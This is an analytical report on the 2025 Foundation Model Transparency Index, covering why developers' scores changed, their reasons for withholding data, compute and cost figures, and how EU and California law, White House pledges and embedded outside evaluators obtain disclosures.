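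Mistral also lost 22 points outside the upstream group, from 40 to 18. It earned nothing for model information, risks, or rules on the model's behavior. A developer can publish any of these without releasing weights, and Anthropic earned all four points on behavior for a closed model. Mistral probably disclosed less about Medium 3 than it could have, but its missing report makes it impossible to tell how much of the 37-point fall is due to this.

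### OpenAI: 49 to 35

OpenAI's two scores are easier to compare than Mistral's because OpenAI wrote its own report and had a closed flagship model in both years. Its model score fell seven points, from 20 of 33 to 13 of 30. It also lost at least four of its seven upstream points, and its downstream score fell by no more than three points.

Some of these losses came from changes to the test. In earlier editions, OpenAI had earned two points for inputs and outputs, which were later merged, and credit for letting outsiders use GPT-4 through its online service. The new access indicators cover free credits for researchers, special access for particular groups, open weights, and protocols that connect AI agents to other software. OpenAI earned none of these four points, though outsiders could use o3 much as they had used GPT-4.

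Other losses came from OpenAI publishing less. It no longer named its computing supplier and wrote much less about how it enforces its rules. The system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, described OpenAI's use of human reviewers and automated systems to find misuse, and its penalties, which ranged from warnings to temporary suspensions and bans. In the system card for o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a statement that the model can refuse to create an image if a request may break the rules.

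Enforcement usually applies to a whole service, so OpenAI probably still suspended people in 2025, and its older description may still have been accurate. But readers can't assume that, and OpenAI could easily have repeated or updated the description in its report. Its lower score may partly reflect how little effort it put into the report.

OpenAI remained relatively open about safety, earning three of the five points on risks and four of the five on safeguards built into the model. Meta, whose overall score was only four points lower, earned one of those ten points. The two companies, which scored highest among the six long-running participants in 2023, fell for rather different reasons.

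As with Meta, the timing of OpenAI's decline is uncertain. The researchers scored OpenAI on GPT-4 in both earlier editions, and it gained only one point between them. Its 2024 score essentially reflected what it had disclosed about a model from March 2023. The index has no scores for the several models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and o3.

### The smaller falls

Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs lost between two and nine points each. The scorers had initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company, and most of the indicators were new, so a fall of two points at Amazon, or five or six at Anthropic and Google, is too small to show that a company became less transparent overall.

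A developer's total score can change little even when an important disclosure practice changes. Stanford HAI reported that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 very late. People were already using the model by then, and British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

Most indicators don't penalize lateness, as long as the information is public when the researchers score the company. A company that publishes everything six months late could therefore score almost as well as one that publishes it on release day. The two exceptions require a company to publish its tests of the model's capabilities and risks when it releases the model. Google didn't earn the one on risks.

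### How Stanford and the press presented the fall

The index's researchers titled their December 2025 announcement *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* and wrote that Meta and Mistral had become significantly less transparent. But they also told readers to keep the "change in criteria" in mind when comparing the 2024 and 2025 averages. Stanford University (2025) kept that warning when it published the announcement on its news site. In the paper, Wan and colleagues also compare the nine companies scored in both years.

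The warning had disappeared by April 2026, when Stanford HAI published its annual AI Index, a widely read survey of the field. The AI Index is a separate project from the transparency index, though the same institute is behind both. Its chapter on the subject, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), has eight main findings, one of which is "AI companies grew less transparent this year." The evidence given is that the average rose from 37 to 58 and then dropped to 40. (The exact figure is 40.69, which rounds to 41.)

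The chapter does not mention the new indicators or the change in companies. A footnote to its chart of the 2025 results by topic lists the topics of the earlier editions, including data labor and feedback, which are no longer separate topics.

The headline that companies became less transparent has some support, since scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years, and there are clear examples of companies publishing less. But the drop in the average score from 58 to 40 is poor evidence for it, because about two-thirds of that drop came from scoring different companies. It would have been fairer to compare the same nine companies, whose average fell from 55 to 49 on a mostly new test.

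In *Inside the AI Index*, a summary on the institute's website, Lynch (2026) repeated the two averages without the warning and wrote that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. The 2025 scores only partly support the claim about transparency. Developers of the models that probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it, but Anthropic and Google both scored slightly above average overall, and the image company Midjourney tied for last.

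The average score had risen only once, over seven months, before it fell from 58 to 40, and the researchers changed their method both times. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* nevertheless cited the fall as a decline in the overall level of disclosure, and UNU, the United Nations University, described transparency as "backsliding" after two straight years of improvement.

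## Which developers disclose most, and why others withhold

Most developers' scores fell in 2025, but IBM's rose from 64 in the second edition to 95 in the third, and Writer's rose from 56 to 72. AI21 Labs and Amazon slipped a little in 2025 but still scored far above their 2023 levels, with AI21 Labs up from 25 to 66 and Amazon up from 12 to 39 over the two years.

IBM improved in all three groups of indicators and earned every upstream point. Of the 16 points Writer gained, 11 were downstream, partly because of the new rule that gives companies credit for explaining what they don't know. AI21 Labs and Amazon made all their gains by 2024. Much of Amazon's gain probably came from launching a product that had been unfinished in 2023, since it still discloses little about how it builds its models. In 2025 it earned two of the 12 points for data acquisition, one of the nine for compute and none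 of the five for data properties.

### What IBM and Writer disclosed

In 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost, how much computing went into them, and how much energy and water the training used. IBM's figures are for Granite 3.0 8B, an earlier model in the same series as its flagship, Granite 3.3. Writer's figures are for its flagship, Palmyra X5, and appear in Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*.

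| | IBM (Granite 3.0 8B) | Writer (Palmyra X5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $7–8 million |
| Model size | 8 billion parameters | 456 billion parameters, 50 billion active at a time |
| Training text | 12 trillion tokens | 4 trillion tokens |
| Compute, final training run | 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute, including experiments | 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (all Granite 3.0 models) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
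| Chip hours, final run | 832,102 | 340,000 |
| Energy | 757 megawatt-hours | 140 megawatt-hours |
| Carbon dioxide | 295 tonnes | 55 tonnes |
| Water | 2.1 million liters | 28,000 liters |

Most of IBM's figures are consistent. IBM calculated its compute by multiplying chip hours by a measured speed. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives almost the same answer, 5.8 × 10²³ operations. But IBM also reported using 768 chips over 120 days, which would be 2.2 million chip hours, well over twice the total it reported. The chips may have been idle or doing other work for much of that time.

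IBM divided its $10 million into $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for testing training settings, the final pre-training run and post-training. It priced all of this at $2.25 per chip hour, so the total apparently leaves out salaries and the fees IBM paid for data. Even so, the breakdown gives outsiders useful information they would struggle to estimate, such as the final pre-training run's one-fifth share of the cost.

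Writer's numbers are harder to believe. For them to be right, each chip must have averaged about 980 trillion operations per second, roughly the highest speed an NVIDIA H100 can reach in the number format most developers use for training. Training runs usually reach less than half that speed, and Writer said that some of its chips were older A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s. Writer also reported doing twice as much computing as IBM with less than a fifth of the energy.

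Writer's cost figures are also hard to reconcile with its compute figures. The company attributed $6 million to compute and $1.5 million to research and development, which Wan and colleagues interpret as 80% for the final run and 20% for research. But according to Writer's compute figures, experiments used 24 times as much computing as the final run. Writer still received every point for compute and cost because the scorers don't check whether figures are accurate.

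IBM and Writer differed most on where their data came from. IBM named its largest public datasets, including FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. It was the only developer to name its suppliers of licensed data (OntoChem, Webhose, IEEE and Scale) and the only one to release code for training and running its model. Writer didn't name its public datasets, its licensed sources or its web crawler. It described in detail the instructions that annotators received, but said it didn't know how its suppliers treated data workers, and that statement earned it a point on the treatment of data workers.

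IBM's answers about human-generated data are also open to question. In its report for Stanford CRFM, IBM said it had acquired no new data of this kind, which earned it three points. But IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes outside companies supplying Granite with safety data and human-written examples. Both statements could be true if that material went only into later models or add-ons.

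### How companies use their scores

IBM's own statements support the idea that a good score helps it sell. In an IBM Research article, researcher Heiko Ludwig said the pitch to Granite customers had always been "Here is how the sausage is made." The article calls transparency one of Granite's selling points from the beginning and lists IBM's score of 95 among the credentials that support the pitch. It also says Granite's creators had both ethical and business reasons for being transparent.

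IBM was already advertising its index score in 2024, when the score was 64. On the day that year's edition came out, IBM (2024) published an article calling Granite "one of the most transparent LLMs in the world". CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, reported that Granite hadn't scored highest but had beaten the models of the other major companies. IBM later cited Granite's "top five rank" in the index alongside an auditor's certification of how it manages the model.

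After the 2025 edition, IBM told potential customers that Granite had the highest score ever recorded while most other developers' scores had fallen. IBM was using its rivals' falling scores to sell its own product, much as the index's creators had hoped companies would. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* also cites the top ranking, and announces that IBM has published machine-readable details of its Granite 4.0 models and their data. This suggests that IBM's disclosures now go beyond the index, though IBM doesn't credit the index for this.

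These statements show that IBM values a high score, but not that it disclosed more to get one. If transparency guided Granite from the start, as IBM says, its score may mostly reflect disclosures it already planned to make. The Stanford groups behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google but say these did not affect the results.

### Business customers

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores mainly to business customers, who want more information than consumers do. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it may have more reason to ask about training data and safety tests than someone choosing a chatbot for personal use.

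To test this, the researchers grouped developers by what they offer. Hybrid developers had both a consumer app in Google's Android store and their own paid service for programmers. Business-focused developers had only the service, and consumer-focused developers had only the app.

| Type | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Business-focused | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 |
| Hybrid | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, xAI | 30 |
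| Consumer-focused | Meta, Midjourney | 23 |

Part of the gap exists because all four business-focused companies prepared their own reports. But the other three companies that did so, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36, still far below the business-focused companies.

Amazon is the main counterexample to this explanation, because it has many business customers but scored below the average for all developers. Its answers about data and compute in Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* are mostly one-sentence refusals without a reason. Some other answers are too incomplete to earn a point. For example, Amazon said it licenses articles from The New York Times but not whether it had other suppliers, and it listed the types of chip it used but not how many.

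Amazon earned all five points on safeguards for products and customers, so it seems to publish what customers need to operate its models but little about how it made them. It did much the same with a later model, Nova 2 Lite. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, gave Amazon's public summary of that model's training data a C+. In its assessment, *Nova 2 Lite*, the group criticized the summary for its general descriptions and for not listing large public datasets.

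Large buyers can also get information privately, under confidentiality agreements. Public disclosure makes more sense for a company that still has to win customers' trust. Writer and AI21 Labs are small, and IBM, though large, isn't known as a leading maker of AI models. Amazon already sells cloud computing to many companies, so it needs a good score on the index less. Cohere also sells mainly to businesses but declined to take part in 2024 and again in 2025, which also suggests that having business customers isn't enough to make a company disclose.

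### Smaller models with less to protect

IBM may also have disclosed more because it had fewer valuable secrets. Granite 3.0 8B is a small model, and IBM had already replaced it with newer versions by the time it published the figures. Meta used nearly nine times as many chip hours to train Llama 4. AI21 Labs' disclosures are consistent with this explanation, since it revealed much more about the computing used for its aging Jurassic-2 than for the newer Jamba-1.6.

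However, size alone doesn't explain the scores. Writer reported that its current flagship has 456 billion parameters, 57 times as many as IBM's Granite 3.0 8B. DeepSeek, whose R1 was one of the strongest models of early 2025, earned four of the nine compute points, more than any other developer except IBM and Writer. Mistral and Midjourney were not among the biggest developers, yet they earned no upstream points.

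How much a company discloses probably depends more on how close it is to the lead than on the size of its model. None of the companies usually considered leaders, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, disclosed its training compute in 2025. They have the most to lose if a rival learns their methods. IBM and Writer were unlikely to reveal anything the leaders didn't already know.

### Staff time and sample answers

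Writing 100 answers takes work, especially when the information is spread across several departments. Companies had four weeks to prepare their reports, or up to six if they asked for more time. The response phase took further effort. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy.

But a lack of staff can't be the main reason for low scores. Writer listed only 22 people working on its model but finished second. In their acknowledgments, Wan and colleagues name seven people at Google who dealt with the index, compared with four at IBM and two at AI21 Labs. The six established technology companies averaged 41 points and the seven startups 40, so greater resources gave no clear advantage.

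Good records probably help with disclosure more than a large staff does. IBM researcher Petros Zerfos told IBM Research that the company tracks the origin of the exact documents it trains on and keeps a record of most of what it discards. Such records let a company answer questions about its data quickly, without having to reconstruct the information.

The sample answers the researchers sent out in 2025 clearly helped too. In the sample on payment for licensed data, the developer said it couldn't discuss two suppliers "due to contractual terms that prohibit public disclosure." IBM used exactly those words about Webhose. IBM may just have reused the wording to fill in the form efficiently, since it was still describing its own contract.

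Writer went further when the researchers asked for the purpose of each of its data processing methods. It listed five of the six purposes from the sample, in nearly the same words and the same order, without matching them to its methods. The scorers gave Writer the point, although readers learn almost nothing from the answer because it would fit nearly any developer.

Still, copying a format can't produce facts that a company refuses to release. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI received the same samples and scored between 31 and 41. IBM's answers also contain many figures the samples couldn't have supplied, such as the measured speed of its chips. The samples probably raised the scores of companies that were already willing to answer, and by more than the added information justified.

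### Open weights

Developers of open-weight models averaged 50 points in 2025, while developers of closed models averaged 35. The gap has varied a lot with the companies included, from 20 points in 2023 to two in 2024.

Apart from the three top scorers, open-weight and closed developers had the same average score in 2025. Among open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Among closed developers, Writer scored 72 and the other seven averaged 30.

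Developers that release a model's weights can't keep its size and architecture secret, since anyone who downloads the model can see them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned three of the four points for model information, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. But the weights don't reveal the training data or energy use.

These explanations are impossible to separate properly with only 13 companies. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, wrote their own reports and were not competing for the lead in AI capabilities. Amazon, which is not among them, shares the first two traits and arguably the third. The difference may simply be that some companies' managers care more about transparency than others', an explanation Wan and colleagues also favor.

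### The Frontier Model Forum companies

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its director describes its mission in the *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) as advancing the safety and security of frontier AI through best practices, research and information-sharing. These five companies scored close together in the middle of the ranking, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31.

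If membership had nothing to do with rank, a given five of the 13 developers would fall within a span of six places only about 3% of the time. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the researchers also compared developers by country, business model and other traits, and checking many groupings raises the odds of finding a striking pattern by chance.

Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. They are already well known, so a top score would bring them few new customers, while a place at the bottom could attract bad press and questions from politicians. Amazon's scores fit this explanation. It finished last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41 the next year, and then stopped improving.

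Meta's history fits this explanation less well. Its score fell 29 points in 2025 and it finished below DeepSeek, even though it wrote its own report and could respond to its first scores. A company trying to protect its rank could easily have done more. Microsoft, the Forum's sixth member, declined to take part and so avoided any risk of a low rank.

The five companies might also have ended up in the middle without thinking about the index. Large companies have legal and policy departments that publish usage rules, privacy policies and safety documents for other reasons, and these earn points downstream. They also keep their data and training methods from competitors, which loses them points upstream. The Forum members followed this pattern, scoring below the other companies upstream and slightly above them downstream.

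One could distinguish the two explanations by counting how many of each member's points came from information it published only because the researchers asked. If there were hardly any, the companies probably weren't managing their rank. It would also be evidence against rank management if a member stayed at the bottom for several editions without reacting, or if one worked hard for a top score.

Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but they found that some members disclose very similar information. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, missing those for its policy on deleting user data and its rewards for people who report flaws. Meta had a similar total but matched each of the other four on fewer than 70 indicators.

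### Trade secrets

Google often explained why it withheld information, and its reasons were the most detailed of any developer's. It declined to disclose some information on 30 indicators, compared with 33 for Amazon and 27 for Anthropic.

On compute, Google argued that each number might reveal little by itself but that several together could reveal its approach. The six-operations rule of thumb supports this argument, because anyone who knows two of a model's compute, size and amount of training data can estimate the third. For example, a competitor could have estimated from Writer's compute and data figures that its model uses about 50 billion parameters at a time, even if Writer hadn't disclosed that number.

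Finding the right balance between these quantities is expensive. IBM used 37% of its computing for the data mixture, 17% for tuning the training settings, and 16% for pre-training. A rival that could infer the results of such experiments would save a lot of money. Google also worried that attackers could use the details to reverse-engineer its models and find weaknesses.

However, a total compute figure doesn't reveal which data a company chose or how it trained on it, and these are probably the more valuable secrets. Google's argument is strongest against disclosing everything at once and weaker as a reason to disclose none of it, yet Google published neither its compute nor the size of its training data. The index's sample answers on compute refer developers to the Forum's guidance on how to measure it. Google, a founding member of the Forum, endorsed that method but declined to publish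 the result.

Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantage. Google similarly called the total cost of its models highly confidential. Both explanations are believable, but a company could give them for almost anything it would rather not publish.

### Data poisoning and privacy

In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google also warned that detailed information about training data could help attackers. In a data poisoning attack, someone plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, hoping to change how the model behaves. An attacker who knows a developer's exact sources can concentrate on those. Google added that such details could help people reconstruct private information from the training data.

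The risk of poisoning is a serious reason not to publish a full list of websites. It applies less to the five largest public datasets, which are what developers are asked to name for the index, because attackers can already guess that developers use the popular ones. IBM named its datasets despite the risk. Poisoning also doesn't explain why Google withheld the size of its data or the mix of languages. On those indicators, Google wrote only that it doesn't disclose the information.

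Google and Anthropic earned the point for describing how they protect their models' weights from theft. They evidently think a company can discuss security in general terms without making an attack easier, and the same might be true of training data.

### Environmental figures

Google's complaint that the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects is hard to dispute. Meta's emissions for Llama 4 fall from 1,999 tonnes to zero after counting its clean energy purchases. IBM assumed 2.83 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, based on a measurement at its own data center, while Writer used a figure of 0.2 liters from published research. A company can therefore look much worse than others because it counts more of its environmental effects.

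But this is a better reason to explain the method, as the index requires, than to publish nothing. IBM gave its assumptions, so anyone who prefers different ones can easily redo the calculation. Google could do the same, and figures from a leading company might help establish a standard.

### Copyright and legal risk

Wan and colleagues add a reason that Google doesn't list. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and naming a source could help someone sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. A company also has good reason not to mention this motive, since admitting that its sources are a legal risk could be damaging.

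IBM's behavior supports the explanation. The company says it avoided copyrighted content and filtered out pirated material, so it has less to fear from naming its sources. It also promises to protect customers who use Granite on its platform from copyright claims, which would be very risky if it didn't know what was in its data. Writer, whose report placed second, also fits the explanation because it disclosed its costs and computing but not the names of its datasets.

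Legal risk may also discourage companies from disclosing safety information, since Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's risks could make lawsuits from harmed customers more likely. Neither concern explains why a company would withhold data on its energy use.

### Do competitors' disclosures answer these objections?

As in 2023, the researchers generally reply that other companies already disclose the same facts. They point out that some developers earned none of the points on a major upstream topic while others earned at least 90%, and conclude that companies can choose whether to disclose. Leaving out IBM, the top scores still passed 90% on data acquisition, where AI21 Labs earned 11 of 12 points, and on compute, where Writer earned all nine, but the best score on data properties was two out of five.

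Leading developers can still argue that disclosure would hurt them more than it would hurt others. IBM can publish its compute figures without helping anyone overtake it, but that doesn't show that Google can. The 2025 edition includes no company at the front of the field that published these figures for its current model and kept its lead, which would be the most convincing counterexample.

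## Disclosure obtained by law, pledges and outside evaluators

The index's researchers can only ask companies for information. Governments can fine companies that refuse, and they have also collected voluntary pledges. In late 2026, two leading developers began giving selected outsiders access to information the public can't see. Each of these methods covered different companies than the index did and obtained different information from them.

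### Did the index influence the laws?

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the index's first edition into the EU AI Act's rules for foundation models and into the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress.

The dates don't support the idea that the index led to the EU AI Act's main public requirement, a summary of training data. In April 2023, The Verge's *Eu ai act disclose copyright training data report* described a late amendment to the draft Act that could force companies to disclose copyrighted training material. Stanford HAI announced the index almost six months later, on October 18.

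The researchers behind the index probably had some influence on the Act too, perhaps through earlier work. Before the index existed, Bommasani and others had scored companies against the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which already covered computing power. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call this the first assessment of major AI companies and mention that it came with recommendations for EU legislators.

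The claim is more plausible for the American bill, which Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced in December 2023, two months after the index's first edition. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers must publish about their training data and methods. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress without becoming law.

The index and the EU's official form for the training-data summary also group data sources in similar ways. Wan and colleagues say they deliberately aligned their 2025 indicators with the form. They designed the indicators in early 2025, and the European Commission published the form that July, so they presumably worked from a draft. The advocacy group Open Future claims in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the form follows categories the group had proposed.

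### What EU law makes public

The EU Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what the index calls a foundation model. Companies that offer one in the EU must document its size, architecture, training computation and energy use, among other things. These are some of the facts that developers most often withheld from the index in 2025. Companies give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They give a different set of documents to businesses that build on the model, but the public gets neither set.

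The main public document is the training-data summary, which is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the six-page form. A company identifies itself and its model, then describes its data by source: public datasets, private data, material it collected from websites, user data, and synthetic data. The last part covers how the company respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

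The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline". Companies only have to give the size of their training data as a range. For text, the options are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom. AI21 Labs' 1.2 trillion tokens for Jurassic-2 and Writer's 4 trillion for Palmyra X5 would both fall in it.

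The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it for another year. Models already on the market when it took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

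### A year without enforcement

Most leading developers ignored the form at first. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 in November. Both companies described their training data only briefly in the documents released with the models, as before. Mistral did much the same. Open Future judged in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that none of the three came close to the required detail.

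By January 12, 2026, an exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five summaries. In March, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies without one, and suggested that they were exploiting the gap before enforcement. Around July, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted completed forms for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Anthropic, Mistral or xAI.

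The number of public summaries then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, which includes two of the three people who did the January count, reported 39 summaries on August 7 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

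The timing suggests that the threat of fines prompted companies to publish summaries that the legal duty alone had not. The threat probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because companies also released more models and the group kept searching for summaries. The group also grades each summary from A+ to F and lists the models without one, so these companies faced a public ranking as well as a regulator.

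### Summaries from developers in the index

Nine of the thirteen developers scored in 2025 have published at least one summary. The next table compares the summaries' grades with the points each developer earned that year on the 17 indicators for data acquisition and data properties. The first grade is for transparency, meaning how clear and complete the summary is, and the second is for how useful the summary is to people who want to act on it. If a developer has several summaries, the table shows one.

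| Developer | Data points in 2025 (of 17) | Summary found by December 2026 | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17 | None | – |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | Not listed by the tracker | – |
| Writer | 9 | None | – |
| Meta | 5 | Muse Spark | C, D+ |
| Google | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | C+, C |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | C, D+ |
| DeepSeek | 3 | DeepSeek-V4 | D+, D+ |
| Alibaba | 3 | Not listed by the tracker | – |
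| Amazon | 2 | Nova 2 Lite | C+, C+ |
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-6 Astra | C+, D+ |
| Midjourney | 0 | Image and video models | D, D+ |
| Mistral | 0 | Mistral Large 3 | C, C |
| xAI | 0 | Grok 4.5 | C, C |

The three developers that disclosed nothing about their data to the index have all published summaries, but the tracker lists none for the three that disclosed the most. Adobe, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part in the index in 2025, now also have summaries under the law.

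IBM's absence is surprising because it scored 95 and signed the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Accountability Lab lists four Granite models without a summary, but it calls its analysis preliminary and may have missed a document. IBM has published details of Granite 4.0's data in another format, so it may have disclosed more than the form requires without filling it in. Writer also has two models on the list of those without a summary. Palmyra X5 was already its flagship in May 2025, so it appears to have until 2027 to publish a summary, but the newer Palmyra X6 does not.

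None of the nine developers got a grade above C+. The best grades went to smaller open projects such as those of the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Among developers from earlier editions of the index, Hugging Face got two B+ grades, and Aleph Alpha got an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

### Do the summaries reveal anything new?

Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* confirms that the company used public datasets of text and images, and that it excludes websites that have opted out through controls such as robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. But in the field for the names of large public datasets, Midjourney wrote only that it used "a wide variety of data publicly accessible online."

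Most of the companies whose summaries the AI Accountability Lab had read by August named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, which is more than several of them had told the index. They didn't say which version they used, and because Common Crawl regularly releases new ones, publishers can't check whether their pages were included. No company listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the form asks for them. Some, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, and a website owner needs a crawler's name to block it.

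Some answers were too vague to be useful. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may" use a particular method to filter illegal content. Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI put one on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the model's documentation.

These summaries, except perhaps Midjourney's, describe newer models than the ones the index scored in 2025, so they don't supply the information missing for the scored models. They also don't cover computing power, energy or cost. As with the index, nobody routinely checks the answers. WilmerHale notes that the Commission won't audit the training data itself, though it can act on complaints and on warnings from its scientific advisers.

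So far, many companies have disclosed a little information under the law, while a few have disclosed a lot through the index. That could change if the Commission starts rejecting weak summaries. The AI Accountability Lab writes that the AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied.

### The Code of Practice

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Bommasani, who leads the index, was one of the Code's 13 authors. In the 2025 edition of the index, the eight developers that had signed all or part of the Code averaged 45 points, 11.2 more than the five that hadn't signed.

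The Code can't explain this gap, because the Commission published it on July 10, 2025, after companies had prepared their reports. Wan and colleagues don't believe it affected how much companies disclosed. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

The gap also depends heavily on individual companies. It shrinks to about four points without IBM and grows to 19 if xAI, which signed only part of the Code, counts as a non-signatory.

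Wan and colleagues see signs that the Code has changed what companies write. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, matching a category in the Code. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation they prepare for regulators, but doesn't require it.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly about safety. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and publish a safety framework that covers their risk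 thresholds and how they protect unreleased model weights.

This overlaps with some areas where developers scored lower on the index. In 2025, few developers published risk tests when they released their models, and only seven of the thirteen disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable. The deadline also means a large developer can no longer publish its documents long after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5.

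But the law doesn't require developers to publish anything about their training data, energy use or exact computing power, so it can't fill the largest gaps the index found. Companies can also redact trade secrets, and they report serious safety incidents to a state office rather than the public. IBM and Writer report training their models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the law is aimed at the leading developers, which had disclosed the least to the index about how they build their models.

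### Pledges to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

Wang and three colleagues, including Klyman and Bommasani, used the index's method to check whether companies had kept these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the answers, a lower rate than in any edition of the index, partly because the pledges were vague. For instance, it is hard to decide what counts as "advancing privacy".

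The 16 companies averaged 53%, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

A company that scored zero did not necessarily break its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public, so a company could protect its model weights carefully without publishing anything about it. Some of the eleven companies also barely develop their own models. Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges define what counts as keeping them and require companies to report publicly what they did, perhaps within six months.

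### From 11 of 16 to 8 of 13

In the 2025 edition of the index, eight of the thirteen developers earned the point for disclosing how they prevent theft of their model weights. Wan and colleagues contrast this with the eleven zeros and explain that the index led some companies to make new disclosures. However, the two figures mostly describe different companies, so the contrast is weak evidence that the index worked better than the pledge.

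Only six companies were in both studies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already earned some credit for weight security in the pledge study, so only IBM and Meta could have gone from no credit to some. The published scores imply that IBM earned the point in 2025 and Meta didn't. The other three developers with the point, AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer, had never made the pledge.

The pledge study also had three indicators for weight security, including one on programs to detect insider threats, while the index had one. The pledge researchers searched only for public documents, while the index let companies add new information.

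IBM is therefore the one clear case in the comparison of a company that went from no credit to a disclosure within about nine months. This fits the pattern of new disclosures in 2024, but it doesn't show that ranking companies works better than collecting pledges, since a government could ask the same question.

The other scores show how much results depend on what a study measures. Among the six companies in both studies, IBM scored lowest on the pledges, at 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score of any company. On the index, IBM scored 95 and OpenAI 35. The pledges were mostly about safety, security and research, where OpenAI publishes a lot, and didn't cover training data or energy use.

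### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 some developers started giving more access to a few chosen outsiders. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

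In November, OpenAI announced a similar program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators with this kind of access can check whether a company's statements are true, which the index's team can't do. With access to Writer's records, for example, they could find out whether its doubtful computing figures are right. An evaluator inside a company can also examine matters that no questionnaire covers or that the company itself doesn't know about.

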